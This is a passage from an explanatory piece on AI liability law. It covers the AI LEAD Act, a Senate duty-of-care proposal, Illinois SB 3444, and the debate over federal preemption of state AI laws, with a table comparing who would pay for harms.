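Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law. People could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or an unreasonably dangerous defect, and so could state and federal attorneys general. A deployer, meaning a business that offers or uses the system, would be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Companies could not use their terms of service to escape liability. The bill resembles the European directive in these respects, but it doesn't have the same presumptions to help claimants prove their case.

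A Senate proposal reported in September 2026 would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm they can foresee. This would work well against companies that put off safety work, because a company that knows of a useful test and postpones it has plainly foreseen some risk. Like negligence, however, the duty would do little about a company that runs every known test and releases a dangerous model anyway. Victims would benefit only if they could sue for a breach themselves.

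In 2026, Illinois considered a bill, SB 3444, that would have exempted the developer of a frontier model from liability for a "critical harm", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. The developer would have had to publish a safety framework and reports about its model, and the exemption would not have covered harm it caused intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that it would reduce serious risks without holding back useful technology. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that transparency should not excuse a company from responsibility.

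In the decision rule, this shield sets λ to zero for most of the worst disasters in exchange for publishing some documents. A company would lose the shield if it acted recklessly, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. It might therefore still be liable if its own staff had warned of the danger and it released the model anyway, but a company that had only been careless would pay nothing. The shield could also discourage testing, because it is harder to prove that a developer consciously ignored a danger it never looked for.

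The rules differ in who would pay and in how well they cover harm from postponed safety work.

| Rule | Stage | Who would pay | Harm caused by deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Applies to new products from 9 December 2026, through national laws | Developer, and a business that builds the model into its product | Covered if it injures a person or damages private property or data |
| UK proposal | Consultation until January 2027 | Producer and others in the supply chain | Probably covered on similar terms |
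| US state product liability law | In force, but courts are still deciding how it applies to chatbots | Developer or maker of the app | Covered if the fault makes the product defective |
| US negligence law | In force | Whoever was careless: developer, deployer or user | Covered if a careful company would have done the work first |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Developer, or a deployer that changes or misuses the system | Covered |
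| Senate duty of care | Proposal reported in September 2026 | Developer that fails to take reasonable care | Covered if the risk was foreseeable |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Proposed in 2026 | Nobody, for most of the largest disasters | Covered only if the company was reckless |
| Nonprofits' suit | Filed in November 2026 | Nobody, because it seeks an order and not money | Prevented, if the order came in time |

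"Nobody" in the table means that the victims bear the loss. The same often happens under negligence law when a user is to blame, because a criminal who used a chatbot may be impossible to find or have no money. Deployers are easier to find. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California has since passed a law that stops companies that develop or use an AI system from defending themselves by claiming that the system acted autonomously.

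### The fight over federal preemption

American developers may not have to deal with fifty sets of state rules for long, because Congress can preempt, or override, state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the White House also asked Congress to act. Its March 2026 recommendations included barring states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

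Supporters of preemption argue that AI products cross state borders and that a small company can't follow dozens of conflicting laws. They also worry about falling behind China. Opponents answer that Congress has passed nothing to replace the state laws. Both arguments are mostly about regulations such as the transparency laws in California and New York, which require developers to publish their safety plans but don't require them to compensate victims. Injury lawsuits are a separate issue, because courts have applied the same general principles to cars, medicines and ladders without a special law for each.

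Medical devices show what could happen to such lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court decided that patients generally can't sue under state law over the design of a device that passed the government's strictest safety review. Patients lost a remedy, but an agency had at least examined the device before anyone used it. If Congress blocked injury claims against AI developers without requiring a similar review, λ would fall close to zero for those claims and nothing would replace the lost incentive. The proposed rule on unlawful use would have this effect for fraud and cyberattacks, where the developer is usually not the immediate wrongdoer.

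Preemption can also favour victims. The AI LEAD Act would set a nationwide minimum for developers' liability and let states go further. Congress had passed no such law by the end of November 2026, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats won control of the next Congress in the November elections and have stressed the need to regulate AI, according to Head Topics. Trump can veto what they pass, though he has said he is open to more guardrails.
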